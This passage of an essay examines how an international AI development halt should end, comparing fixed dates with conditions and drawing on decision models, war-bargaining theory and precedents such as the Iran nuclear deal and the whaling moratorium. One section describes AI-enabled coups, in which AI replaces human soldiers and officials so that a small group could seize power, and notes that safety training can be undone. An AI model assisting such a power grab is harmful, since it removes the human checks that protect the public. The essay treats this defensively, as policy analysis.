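| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The long waits in Bostrom's analysis mostly require a high starting risk and fairly slow safety progress. If progress is fast, a long wait is unnecessary, and if it is very slow, too many people die during the wait to justify the small reduction in risk. The wait also depends on how much people discount the future. For a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, it rises from zero without discounting to 29 years with a 3% annual discount rate.

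In this model, safety improves smoothly at a rate everyone knows, so a date and a risk threshold give the same result. They can give different results once Bostrom makes the starting risk uncertain and adds safety tests. His decision-maker begins with seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1% to 99%. A system with a 20% risk of catastrophe has a 20% chance of failing each test, so tests can separate terrible systems from passable ones but can't reliably tell 10% from 20%. The best plan is then to launch sooner after repeated passes and later after failures, which a fixed date doesn't allow. Bostrom adds that such a plan is useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

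He also expects safety work to go fastest just after researchers have a system ready to launch, because they can then study the actual system. He would therefore move quickly to that point and pause there, usually for months or a few years. A halt like the one MIRI proposes would stop development well before that point, so if Bostrom is right, it would add research time when each year achieves least. But he assumes that developers can safely hold a finished system while they test it, which people who want an early halt often doubt.

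The largest reservation is moral, because Bostrom leaves future generations for later work. He also says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger of launching against other threats to humanity's survival. As Bostrom summarizes the model, people should wait until the proportional gain in safety from more time no longer exceeds the risk from those other threats. If the AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, as in one of Bostrom's cases, and other threats have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, the best wait is about 38 years instead of nine. Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

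### Growth against extinction

Economists have asked how much danger is worth accepting for faster growth. As Bostrom describes it, Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) models a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. Jones therefore looks for a date to turn AI off, whereas a mandate needs a date to allow it again. His main finding is that the best stopping date depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If AI also reduces deaths from ordinary causes, the planner will accept much more risk.

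A simplified calculation of this kind, with illustrative numbers, shows why. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the planner should keep it running until people value a year of life at ten times a year's consumption. At that point, the 1% risk of extinction offsets the 10% gain in consumption. If people start by valuing a year of life at six times a year's consumption and their utility is the logarithm of consumption, the planner stops after 40 years, at a total extinction risk of about 33%. If the value of extra consumption instead falls with the square of consumption, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

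*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets a much lower limit on acceptable risk than Bostrom's 97%. In its baseline, advanced AI raises growth to 30% a year and people discount the future by 3% a year. Even so, a benevolent planner should refuse to develop it if the one-off risk of extinction exceeds 0.28%. The limits differ so much partly because people in Bostrom's model gain centuries of life, while the benefit in this baseline is faster growth.

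This makes it hard for a mandate to define "safe enough" as a purely technical standard. Two governments could agree completely about the state of alignment research and still disagree about when to end the halt.

### A halt that may not last

In the worked example, a halt has so far lasted until someone ends it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks there is a 35–40% chance that an international deal to slow or pause AI would dissolve or become badly impaired within five years, with the two outcomes about equally likely. His error bars are wide. If the risk is constant, his estimate works out to about 9% a year.

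Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the project puts Plan A's chance at about 48% over ten years. If both figures describe the same deal, most of the danger comes early, and a deal that survives five years has only about a 17% chance of failing in the next five. Friedman objects that inspections can show whether a country is cheating but not why it should keep accepting the deal as relative power changes. That would be a reason to expect trouble later too, as would Gan's finding that growing computing power leaves less and less time to respond to a violation.

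A risk of collapse makes the best end date earlier only if a collapse is worse than an orderly ending. If both leave the world facing the same 50% risk, a collapse just ends the halt sooner than planned, and the halt was still worth trying. Suppose instead that a collapse raises the risk to 60%, because developers restart in a hurry with more chips. With a 9% chance of collapse each year, each year of the halt carries about 0.9 percentage points of extra expected risk, which moves the best end date in the worked example from year 30 to about year 11. If only outright dissolution does this harm, the best date is about year 18.

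This fragility is Lifland's main reason for preferring Plan A to Plan S. If he thought failure very unlikely, he would consider the two plans close in value. Even then he would want to reach superintelligence eventually, probably within 30 to 100 years, partly because pandemics and nuclear war remain dangerous in the meantime.

### Preparing for decades

Scher and colleagues would prepare for a long halt, which they think could last decades. They point out that developers have not yet solved much easier problems than aligning superintelligence, and they call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. In the worked example, that much risk remains after a solution is found, so they would presumably reject the example's year-30 release.

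One can accept part of their case without sharing their view of the danger. In the falling-chance example, a date 20 years too late does much less harm than one 20 years too early, provided that a solution ends the halt at once. Governments also need time to prepare to enforce a long halt. The MIRI draft relies at first on inspectors with physical access to chips, while its members develop tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips. Governments that expected a three-year halt would have little reason to pay for that monitoring. If alignment then took 20 years, they would have to extend the halt without the tools to enforce it.

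Preparing for a halt that lasts decades is a precaution with little downside only if the halt ends when somebody solves alignment. The MIRI draft does not ensure that it would.

### When nobody trusts the curve

A critic could reject this whole exercise because there is no data on how long civilizations take to align superintelligence. The falling curve and the constant 7% have the same median, and no evidence available at the start of a halt could clearly show which is right, yet one implies a backstop at year 30 and the other implies none. Estimates of the danger are just as uncertain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's figure of 75% for a full-speed takeoff, and cites a forecasting group's 25% for an AI takeover by 2100 and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5–10%. These figures don't all measure the same thing, and treaty drafters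 couldn't get a reliable estimate by averaging them.

Analysts call this deep uncertainty, meaning that people don't know the probabilities and can't agree on them. A common response is to look for a plan that does tolerably well across many possible futures. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, takes this approach with five scenarios, which vary by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several control it. Governments can use these scenarios, which are not forecasts, to find policies that would fail badly in some futures.

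To apply the same method to the example, suppose the yearly rate of success is 20%, 7% or 1%, and nobody will say how likely each is. The table shows how many points each end date loses compared with the best end date for that rate. As before, a solution ends the halt early.

| End date | Rate is 20% | Rate is 7% | Rate is 1% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 35 | 26 | 0 | 35 |
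| Year 10 | 5 | 13 | 6 | 13 |
| Year 15 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Year 30 | 0 | 3 | 16 | 16 |
| No date | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Year 15 is never the best choice, though it is always close to the best. This is a respectable argument for having some backstop, and it doesn't require a probability curve. The date is still partly arbitrary, because someone has to choose which rates to include and how heavily to weigh each year. For example, without the 1% column, the best choice would be to have no date.

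Gan asks the stricter question of what a regulator can guarantee without knowing how productive safety research is. The regulator promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay development by at most 12 months. To meet the cap, safety research must make the final system about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger nearly six times. On Gan's central assumption, a laboratory that used all its computing power for safety would need 2.9 months per halving, or at least 17 months in all. Development can take up to 30 months (18 at full speed plus 12 of delay), so the promises look compatible on that assumption. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the regulator cannot keep both promises on any schedule.

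Gan also finds a schedule that works as long as productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone, then develops AI at the normal pace, a year late. At exactly 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed on the central assumption. These results are for one scenario, but any government that promises both a latest date and a safety standard is also promising that safety research will go well enough, which it can't control. It should decide in advance which promise it will break if the research falls short.

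A government could also keep adjusting the limit as it learns. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator facing a company that knows more about its technology and cares less about harm to others. The regulator caps how far the company may scale up in each period, and adjusts the cap as it learns from the technology's use and from the passage of time. The paper proves that such a limit gives the regulator the best worst-case result, whatever the company privately learns. When the technology has finitely many possible levels, it is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace. The result still holds if waiting gives people time to make the technology safer. The regulator would usually want to replace a fixed end date, because if it reached the date with bad news, it would want to extend it.

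This result supports raising a limit gradually as evidence comes in. It does less to answer the critic's objection, because the regulator in the model still starts with a probability that the technology is dangerous, and the proof protects against what the company keeps secret but not against that probability being wrong.

Adjusting the limit also gives the regulator repeated chances to put off the decision. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of cold water. Officials may intend to end the halt next year, and intend the same a year later. Even officials who never waver could keep extending the halt, if each new group in power is healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent endless delay, but worries more about a dominant actor or an international body with broad discretion over timing.

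## Does a fixed end date reassure those under restriction?

Those under restriction have the most to fear from a halt that officials keep extending. A government that expects the restriction to last forever has a reason to refuse to join, to hide chips, or at worst to attack the mandate's holder while it still can. Supporters of a fixed date think it weakens all these motives. Everyone knows the date from the start, anyone can check whether it has passed, and it doesn't depend on the holder's opinion of alignment research. A company might keep its researchers on permitted work during a three-year halt, but it has more reason to move them abroad if the ban is open-ended.

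A missed end date is also hard to disguise. A critic of the AI Futures Project's Plan A points out that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show that missiles are in the air, whereas the warning of an AI takeoff might come from a panel of experts who disagree. A holder whose mandate ends on a condition can say for years that the condition isn't met, and its rivals can't tell whether it is being honest. If the mandate has a fixed end date and the holder is still blocking training runs the day after, its rivals know it has broken its promise.

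A promised end date may not need to be fully believable to reassure those under restriction. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could persuade adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Without that assurance, an adversary might start a preventive war to stop the United States from becoming too strong. They argue that adversaries need only enough confidence in American restraint not to attack, and perhaps only until the balance of power changes. They also note that researchers disagree widely about how likely such a war is.

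### Promises from a party that is growing stronger

The main objection is that the mandate's holder may be able to ignore the end date, and its rivals can foresee this from the start. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why governments fight when a negotiated deal would leave both better off. One of his answers is a commitment problem. A state gaining power can promise to act moderately later, but nobody will be able to enforce the promise once it is stronger. The weakening state may then attack at once, because "it fears the peace it will have to accept".

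In Fearon's account, this can happen even if each side understands the other's motives perfectly. Russian leaders in 1914 might have liked to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive policy, so the promise was hardly worth making. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war, but he does not claim that it caused the war by itself.

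Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how large the shift in power has to be. In one version of the model, fighting destroys a fraction *d* of what is at stake, and the rising side's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining side prefers to fight now when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

If fighting would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough.

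A halt could easily produce a shift of that size if it exempts the holder. Suppose the holder keeps the strongest AI for enforcement and improves it for ten years while its rivals make no progress. The end date would then arrive when the rivals are least able to make the holder honor it. If the halt also binds the holder's own development, the shift may be much smaller.

Fear of AI itself has the opposite effect. If breaking the halt would restart a race that destroys half of what is at stake on average, Δ would have to exceed 100 percentage points, which is impossible. Two governments both this frightened could keep to a halt without trusting each other much. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated would use a far lower *d*.

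### When waiting is better than resisting

A small example with invented numbers shows how believable the date has to be. Suppose a rival government values the freedom to develop AI now at 100. Resisting the mandate has a 50% chance of winning that freedom and otherwise leaves the rival with nothing. The effort subtracts 10 either way, so resisting is worth 40 on average. Waiting is worth 80 if the mandate holder releases the rival on time, because the rival has lost some years, and 20 if the holder ignores the date. Waiting is therefore better only if the rival thinks the chance of release on time is more than one in three.

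Suppose that, for those under restriction, release is worth 80, resisting 40 and continued restriction 20. If *q* is the probability that the mandate holder honours the end date, waiting is worth 80*q* + 20(1 − *q*), which exceeds the value of resisting when *q* is above one third. More generally, waiting is better than resisting when *q* exceeds (*R* − *S*)/(*F* − *S*), where *R*, *F* and *S* are the values of resisting, release and continued restriction.

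| Change to the example | Probability of release needed |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| A longer halt makes release worth only 60 | 50% |
| An ignored date leaves the rival with nothing | 50% |
| Resisting now has an 80% chance of success | 83% |
| Resisting now has a 30% chance of success | None, since waiting is at least as good anyway |
| The rival could resist just as well at the end date | 17% |

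The last row assumes that resisting later is worth 32, which is 40 reduced by the same proportion as the value of a late release. A rival that keeps its strength can risk trusting the holder's promise for a while, because it can still resist if the holder breaks that promise.

A date changes what the rival does only if it raises *q* past the threshold. If the rival in the original example sees a 25% chance of release under a condition and a 45% chance under a date, the date prevents resistance. If the rival thinks the holder will soon be unstoppable and puts the two chances at 5% and 10%, it resists in both cases.

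### What could make the date credible

One safeguard is to make the mandate lapse by default, so that its holder must act openly to extend it. Escape clauses weaken this safeguard. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882 and repeatedly said it would leave. In 1887 it agreed with the Ottoman government to withdraw its troops within three years, but kept the right to send them back if order broke down. France and Russia objected to that right and pressed the sultan not to ratify the agreement. British troops stayed until 1956, so France might have done better to accept the date, though its doubts about British intentions were reasonable.

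A legal default is also of little use if enforcement continues anyway. The designers could make enforcement depend on other governments' continuing consent. For example, five governments might each hold a key to the monitoring system, which would shut down every six months unless three of them renewed it. The mandate's holder would then need two partners to keep enforcing it past its end date. But three governments that wanted to restart AI development could also end the halt early by refusing to renew.

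Another possibility is to leave rivals strong enough to object. Fearon observes that a rising state may have reason to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, because doing so can prevent an attack. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, cites demilitarized zones and abandoned armament programmes as examples of states limiting their own power. In an AI halt, rivals might keep their chips and engineers, or the mandate holder might accept limits on its own systems. Either would make the end date more credible, but rivals that keep their chips can also restart faster when it arrives.

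Plan A goes further by letting each government destroy the other's new data centres. The same critic objects that a government might use this power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China, for example, could gain by destroying both sides' computing power if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's. A threat meant to enforce a release date could therefore make a government more afraid to sign.

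### Costly signals

The holder could also try to show in advance that it intends to leave. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that a trustworthy state can reassure others through gestures that an untrustworthy one would find too risky. His main case was the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for a deal. A leader who planned to invade Western Europe would have been much less willing to do that. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe the hope behind this kind of theory, which is that benign states can sacrifice enough to make a signal credible without making it too risky to send.

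Patell and Guest explain why reassurance is harder when AI might give one state overwhelming power. A holder that secretly plans to keep the mandate gains even more from being trusted than an honest one does, so it will make the same sacrifices up front. Public promises may not bind the holder either. Its voters might not punish it for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to. The people in charge can also change, since a ten-year mandate would span parts of at least three American presidential terms.

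Patell and Guest see more promise in arrangements where a state gives something up and recovers it only by keeping its word. The United States could, for instance, house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its commitment. Under a similar arrangement, the holder of a mandate would forfeit its chips if it stayed past the end date.

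Patell and Guest warn that if the deposit is returned on a fixed schedule, a state can behave well until it has recovered everything and then do as it likes. A mandate holder's chips should therefore stay abroad for some time after the release. Even then, the holder might take them back by force, or AI might have made it so rich that it could afford to lose them. Patell and Guest call such arrangements speculative, and no government is close to adopting one.

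### Enforcement that needs fewer people

Rulers who ignore the end of their terms have usually needed a lot of help. Yahya Jammeh, the president of the Gambia, lost an election in December 2016 and refused to leave when his term ended on January 19, 2017. Parliament gave him another 90 days, but neighbouring countries sent troops, and the head of his army said his soldiers would not fight them. Jammeh left on January 21.

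Even dictators now rely on soldiers to use force and on officials to run the government, and those people can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this safeguard. AI systems that surpass the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could do much of the work of these soldiers and officials. A small group with exclusive access to such systems could then seize power, even in an established democracy.

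Rivals might have less reason to believe a fixed end date under an AI mandate than under most governments, because AI might be doing the enforcement from the first day. Many human inspectors might refuse to keep working after the mandate expired, but if AI monitored the data centres and could shut them down remotely, the holder might need only a few loyal engineers to continue enforcing the restrictions.

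Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing frontier AI with several stakeholders, auditing it for secret loyalties, and buying systems for critical government work from more than one independent provider. A mandate could likewise split detection and shutdown between AI systems from different suppliers, controlled by different governments, so that the holder would again need accomplices to misuse it.

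Goertzel suggests another safeguard, writing the end date into the AI's own goals, but this would reassure rivals only if they believed it had worked. Patell and Guest discuss similar guarantees for AI that respects other countries' sovereignty, and these face much the same difficulties. No one yet knows how to train an AI to refuse requests reliably, and anyone with the underlying model can often undo the training cheaply. A suspicious rival would need evidence that the enforcement AI still had the guarantee and that the holder had no secret system without it.

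### Bargaining between Washington and Beijing

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

A fixed end date would partly reassure China, because a five-year halt would not make its disadvantage permanent. But if the halt froze a US lead of seven or eight months, China would still be about that far behind when it ended, or further behind if the United States had accumulated more chips. Beijing would therefore have reason to bargain over the terms of the restart as well as the date, perhaps by asking for a limit on both countries' computing power.

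A threat to throttle China's progress could persuade it to wait without reassuring it. In the numerical example, cutting the chance of successful resistance from 50% to 30% makes waiting worthwhile without making release any more likely. China might sign under that pressure and still plan to cheat. It would also wonder why a government that could throttle it during the talks would stop when the halt ended. The threat would undermine the end date less if Washington agreed to give up specific means of throttling on a published schedule.

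Some in China have already expressed suspicion of AI safety cooperation. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American visitor to Beijing recalls saying that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. His Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

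China may also see less need for a deal than Americans expect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. The critic of Plan A doubts that a confident and rising China would accept such an intrusive agreement, especially if it thinks it can catch up on its own. An author of the plan replied that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would become keener if China were catching up. The two governments might therefore want a deal at different times, and the one that expected to be ahead later would prefer to postpone it.

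A fixed end date offers only limited reassurance because it doesn't show that the other side will comply in the meantime. The main point of *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) is that restraint is rational only if each side is confident the other is also constrained. China might fully believe that a halt would end in 2031 and still refuse to join because it expected the United States to cheat in 2028. In September 2026 neither Trump nor Xi wanted a slowdown, according to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026), and *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) saw an opening only for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Wagman would start with agreement on which warning signs should make both countries slow down and on ways to detect and penalize cheating, which seems more realistic than starting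 with a long halt.

### A rival that can wait

If the end date is credible, a patient rival could wait for it, as critics said the Taliban did in Afghanistan. An ambitious government could comply with an AI halt, keep its best engineers together and plan to race as soon as it ended.

The objection that rivals can wait out a fixed end date is weaker if the halt is meant to gain time for alignment research. A rival that complies for five years while it waits still gives the mandate's holder five years for that research. A temporary lull was much less useful to the United States in Afghanistan, because it needed the Taliban to accept the Afghan government permanently.

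A rival's willingness to wait does more damage when the holder needs its active help, for example in building successor institutions. Suppose a rival loses 4 points for each remaining year of the halt and would lose 10 by accepting permanent inspections afterwards. With five years left, it would accept inspections in return for immediate release, which would save it 20 points. With two years left, release would save it only 8, so it would do better to refuse and wait. The rival would want more in return for accepting inspections each year as the date approaches, so a holder that wants lasting inspections should negotiate them early, ideally before the halt begins.

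Condition-based termination gives the rival a better reason to help than a fixed date does, provided that its help brings release closer. A government that could end the halt sooner by opening its laboratories to inspectors might do so, but only if it believed the mandate's holder would recognize the condition when it was met.

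## Can one mandate use both a date and a condition?

A mandate can combine a date, which a rival can wait for, with a condition, which the rival has a reason to help meet. The simplest combinations end the halt at whichever comes first, or only once the date has passed and the condition has been met.

Suppose researchers have a 5% chance of solving alignment each year, the date is 20 years away, and whoever judges the condition never makes a mistake.

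| Rule | Average length of the halt | Chance of ending with alignment unsolved | Average delay after a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date alone | 20 years | 36% | 7 years |
| Condition alone | 20 years | None | None |
| Whichever comes first | 13 years | 36% | None |
| Whichever comes later | 27 years | None | 7 years |

Here the condition alone ends the halt neither too late nor too early, but only because the judge is perfect. A date mainly protects against a bad judge, or against a problem so hard that waiting longer is no longer worthwhile. If the halt ends at whichever comes first, a judge who never finds the condition met can't prolong it past the date. If it ends at whichever comes later, a judge who is too easily satisfied can't end it before the date. Designers can also set a date for a decision and choose what happens if nobody makes one, or relax the halt in stages.

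### The Iran deal and "whichever is earlier"

In 2015 Iran and six powers agreed on limits to its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. *Annex V* of the agreement, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), sets out a timetable that starts from "Adoption Day", October 18, 2015. On "Transition Day", the EU and the United States were to start abolishing sanctions that they had only suspended. Transition Day would come after eight years or when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use, whichever was earlier. The remaining UN restrictions would end after ten years.

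Under this rule, Iran could bring Transition Day forward by satisfying the inspectors, and overcautious inspectors couldn't delay it past the eighth year. But the rule gave no protection if Iran was still dangerous by then. The negotiators handled that risk separately, with a "snapback" clause. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), any participant could complain of "significant non-performance", and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Russia and China could not veto the return of sanctions, because the vote was on continuing the relief.

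The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the next year. The IAEA never reached its conclusion, so Transition Day arrived on its fixed date in October 2023. Britain, France and Germany kept their restrictions anyway, and the UK government's *E3 statement ahead of Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action Transition Day* (2023) cites Iran's non-compliance as the reason. The EU did the same, and *Briefing by EU Ambassador Skoog* records that the deal's dispute procedure had not resolved the matter.

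In July 2025 the three European governments offered to extend the snapback deadline once if Iran resumed talks with Washington, met its inspection duties and addressed its stock of highly enriched uranium. The German Federal Foreign Office's *E3 joint statement on Iran* (2025) describes Iran's response as not serious. On August 28 the three governments triggered the snapback. Their right to do so would expire on October 18, and the procedure took 30 days, so they could have waited only about three weeks longer.

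The resolution to continue Iran's sanctions relief got four of the nine votes it needed, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also failed, as Nichols reported in *United Nations arms embargo, other sanctions reimposed on Iran* (2025). The sanctions returned on September 27, three weeks before they would have ended for good. If an AI mandate gave governments the right to restore a halt until year ten, doubtful governments would probably use it in year nine for the same reason, because it was about to expire.

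The complaint procedure again let a party judge for itself whether the condition had been met. Britain's representative pointed out that a participant only had to believe Iran's breach was significant. The IAEA's reports supported the Europeans on the facts, but nobody had to rule on China's argument that the United States had caused the breach by leaving the deal.

A year later the Council still disagreed about whether the sanctions were in force. Russia held that Resolution 2231 had expired on October 18, 2025, while France replied that the sanctions had returned before then, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The dispute also delayed the selection of the Council's committee chairs by eight months, as Massoud reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*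 (2026).

The snapback restored a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions, but the Council never approved its members. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate (Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). The negotiators had protected the sanctions from a veto but not the panel that would monitor them, so a clause that automatically restores an AI halt would need to restore its inspectors automatically too.

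### Antarctica's ban on mining

The mining ban in the *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* is close to a "whichever comes later" rule. It covers all mineral activity except scientific research. The states that run the Antarctic Treaty can change the ban at any time if they all agree. From 2048, 50 years after the Protocol entered into force, any one of them can also call a review conference, where the voting rules are somewhat looser. Even then, the ban continues unless there is a binding legal regime for mining in force that includes an agreed way to decide whether any mining is acceptable.

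The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* calls it a common misconception that the Antarctic mining ban expires in 2048. The US embassy told Daily Maverick (2024) that all the governing states had reaffirmed in 2023 that the ban "does not expire in 2048 or any other year".

The extra condition makes it much harder to end the ban too early. Governments came close to creating a suitable regime in 1988, when they adopted a convention on Antarctic minerals, but it failed after Australia refused to sign it the next year. The obvious danger is that the ban lasts too long, because an amendment from the review conference needs ratification by every state that had a governing vote in 1991. Those same states would do the mining, so the parties restrained by the ban also decide whether to lift it.

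The Protocol also has a less obvious way to withdraw. A majority of all the parties can adopt an amendment at the conference if it includes three-quarters of the 1991 states. If the amendment hasn't entered into force three years later, any party may withdraw with two years' notice. A single state can block the amendment, but doing so lets every other state leave, possibly as early as 2053. An AI halt with this clause could end without any successor institutions.

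Nobody has tested these rules. The ban on mining in Antarctica has cost its members little because mining there would be so expensive, whereas an AI halt would cost its members a great deal from the first year.

### Swiss crops and whales

In November 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops commercially. It expires on a set date unless parliament extends it, which should limit how long it outlasts the need for it. Parliament has extended it five times, by three to five years each time, and it now runs to the end of 2030. One extension came in 2012, the same year a national research programme reported no evidence that such crops harmed health or the environment.

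Parliament decides for itself, without a binding test, whether the moratorium is still needed. Few Swiss farmers or shoppers wanted the crops, so extending the ban upset hardly anyone. The latest extension also gives parliament time to settle a separate law on newer gene-editing methods. So although the rule contains only a date, having a successor law ready has become an informal condition for ending the moratorium.

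The International Whaling Commission chose the opposite default in 1982. It voted 25 to 7 to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. Its *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* required it to assess the effects by 1990 at the latest and then consider other limits, but the limits would stay at zero if it did nothing.

The Commission's scientists produced a formula for setting safe catches, but the Commission was slow to accept it, and the chair of its scientific committee resigned in protest in 1993. Members then argued for years about inspections. Any change needs three-quarters of the votes cast. The Commission had 88 members in 2020, so if all of them voted, 23 could keep the ban in place.

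Continuation by default has worked very well at keeping the whaling moratorium from ending too early. Whether it has made the moratorium last too long depends on what the moratorium is for. According to the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'*, uncertain science was one reason for the 1982 vote, and differing attitudes to whaling were another. Governments that oppose all commercial whaling won't change their votes even if whale numbers recover. Some supporters of an AI halt never want anyone to build superintelligence, and they too would vote to continue whatever the tests showed. Parties bound by a ban may also leave if they lose hope that it will end, as Japan did in 2019 before it resumed commercial whaling.

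### Easing a ban in stages

Relaxing the mandate in stages somewhat limits the errors of ending it too late or too early, because the first steps can come early and a mistaken step relaxes it only a little. But the judge has to decide again at every step, so the problem of self-judgment recurs.

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy. It affected 21 projects, ten of which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted. In December 2017 the health department adopted a framework for reviewing risky experiments one at a time, and NIH lifted the pause.

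This condition was easy to check because the framework either existed or didn't, but adopting the framework did not show that the experiments were safe. The department that paid for the research also ran the reviews, and NIH chose which proposals to send for review and sent very few. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause. The original pause covered only federal money, so laboratories with other funders could carry on. A gap like that would defeat the purpose of an AI halt.

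Finke recommends a five-year first stage for agreeing on the conditions, but also mentions an approach that might need no stages. Governments could ban AI with particular abilities instead of capping computing power. Those abilities might include replicating itself without help or doing a large share of today's mental work. An accurate enough ban on dangerous abilities could be permanent, whereas a cap needs an exit because it also restricts safe systems. But nobody yet knows how to define those abilities in a way that developers can't get around.

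### The five cases compared

| Case | Stated trigger | If nobody acts | Actual length | Reason for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran deal | Eight years or an IAEA finding for Transition Day; ten years for the remaining UN restrictions | Restrictions lapse | Eight years to Transition Day; the UN terms stopped three weeks short of ten | A complaint brought the old sanctions back, though Russia and China deny it |
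| Antarctic mining ban | Amendment plus a replacement regime, with easier voting from 2048 | Ban continues | Almost 29 years so far | Still in force |
| Swiss crop moratorium | Five years | Ban lapses | 21 years so far | Still in force after five extensions |
| Whaling moratorium | A new decision on catch limits, after an assessment due by 1990 | Ban continues | About 40 years so far | Still in force |
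| US gain-of-function pause | Adoption of a new policy | Pause continues | Three years and two months | The health department adopted a review framework |

Only the gain-of-function pause ended as its designers had planned, and it had the easiest condition to meet. The five cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how often each rule works, but they do suggest that the default matters less than how much decision-makers want the ban. Both the Swiss ban, which lapses by default, and the whaling ban, which continues by default, have lasted for decades.

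### A combined rule for an AI halt

A mandate could give the halt and its holder separate endings. The numbers in this example are only illustrative. The halt begins with a cap of 10^24 operations on training runs, as in the MIRI draft, and four rules govern how it ends:

1. An independent reviewer can raise the cap fourfold at a time, at most every six months, once systems trained under the current cap have passed a published list of tests.
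2. The holder's authority ends after eight years and nobody can extend it. A successor body takes over the inspectors and monitoring systems, having practised with them since year six.
3. From year eight, the cap rises fourfold every year by default. A simple majority of member governments can freeze it for two years at a time, as often as they like.
4. A tribunal decides any dispute about which rule applies within 30 days.

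If governments are deadlocked, the default in the third rule weakens the restriction over several years instead of letting it end overnight or last forever. Five increases multiply the cap by about 1,000.

The tribunal borrows from the Antarctic Protocol, which allows arbitration of disputes about its mining ban. If one side fails to appoint its arbitrator, the president of the International Court of Justice can appoint one instead. If that side doesn't turn up, the hearing can go ahead without it. A similar rule would have made it harder to leave the Iran panel empty.

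| Future | Who must act | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment solved in year four | The reviewer, by approving increases | The cap stays put until year eight |
| Alignment unsolved in year eight | A majority of governments, by voting to freeze the cap | The cap starts to rise |
| Governments disagree about whether alignment is solved | The reviewer before year eight, and a majority of governments after it | The cap stays put until year eight, then rises |

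### Solved early

If researchers solve alignment in year four and the reviewer recognizes it at once, the reviewer can approve five increases by year six. Two years is a moderate delay for checking each step. A reviewer afraid of blame might approve nothing, and the fifth increase would then come by default in year 12. "Whichever comes first" is attractive because the default limits how long a timid reviewer can delay the increases.

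It doesn't limit what governments can do, so a majority that dislikes AI or fears unemployment could keep freezing the cap long after the danger has passed. The moratorium on commercial whaling, adopted in 1982 and still in force, shows how long such a freeze can last.

### Unsolved at the deadline

If alignment is still unsolved in year eight, the holder must leave even though the danger remains. This is tolerable only if the successor body can already enforce the cap, so it needs two years of practice before then. Governments must then vote for a freeze, and vote again every two years. A simple majority suits these votes better than Ackerman's rising majorities, because the danger may not fade with time.

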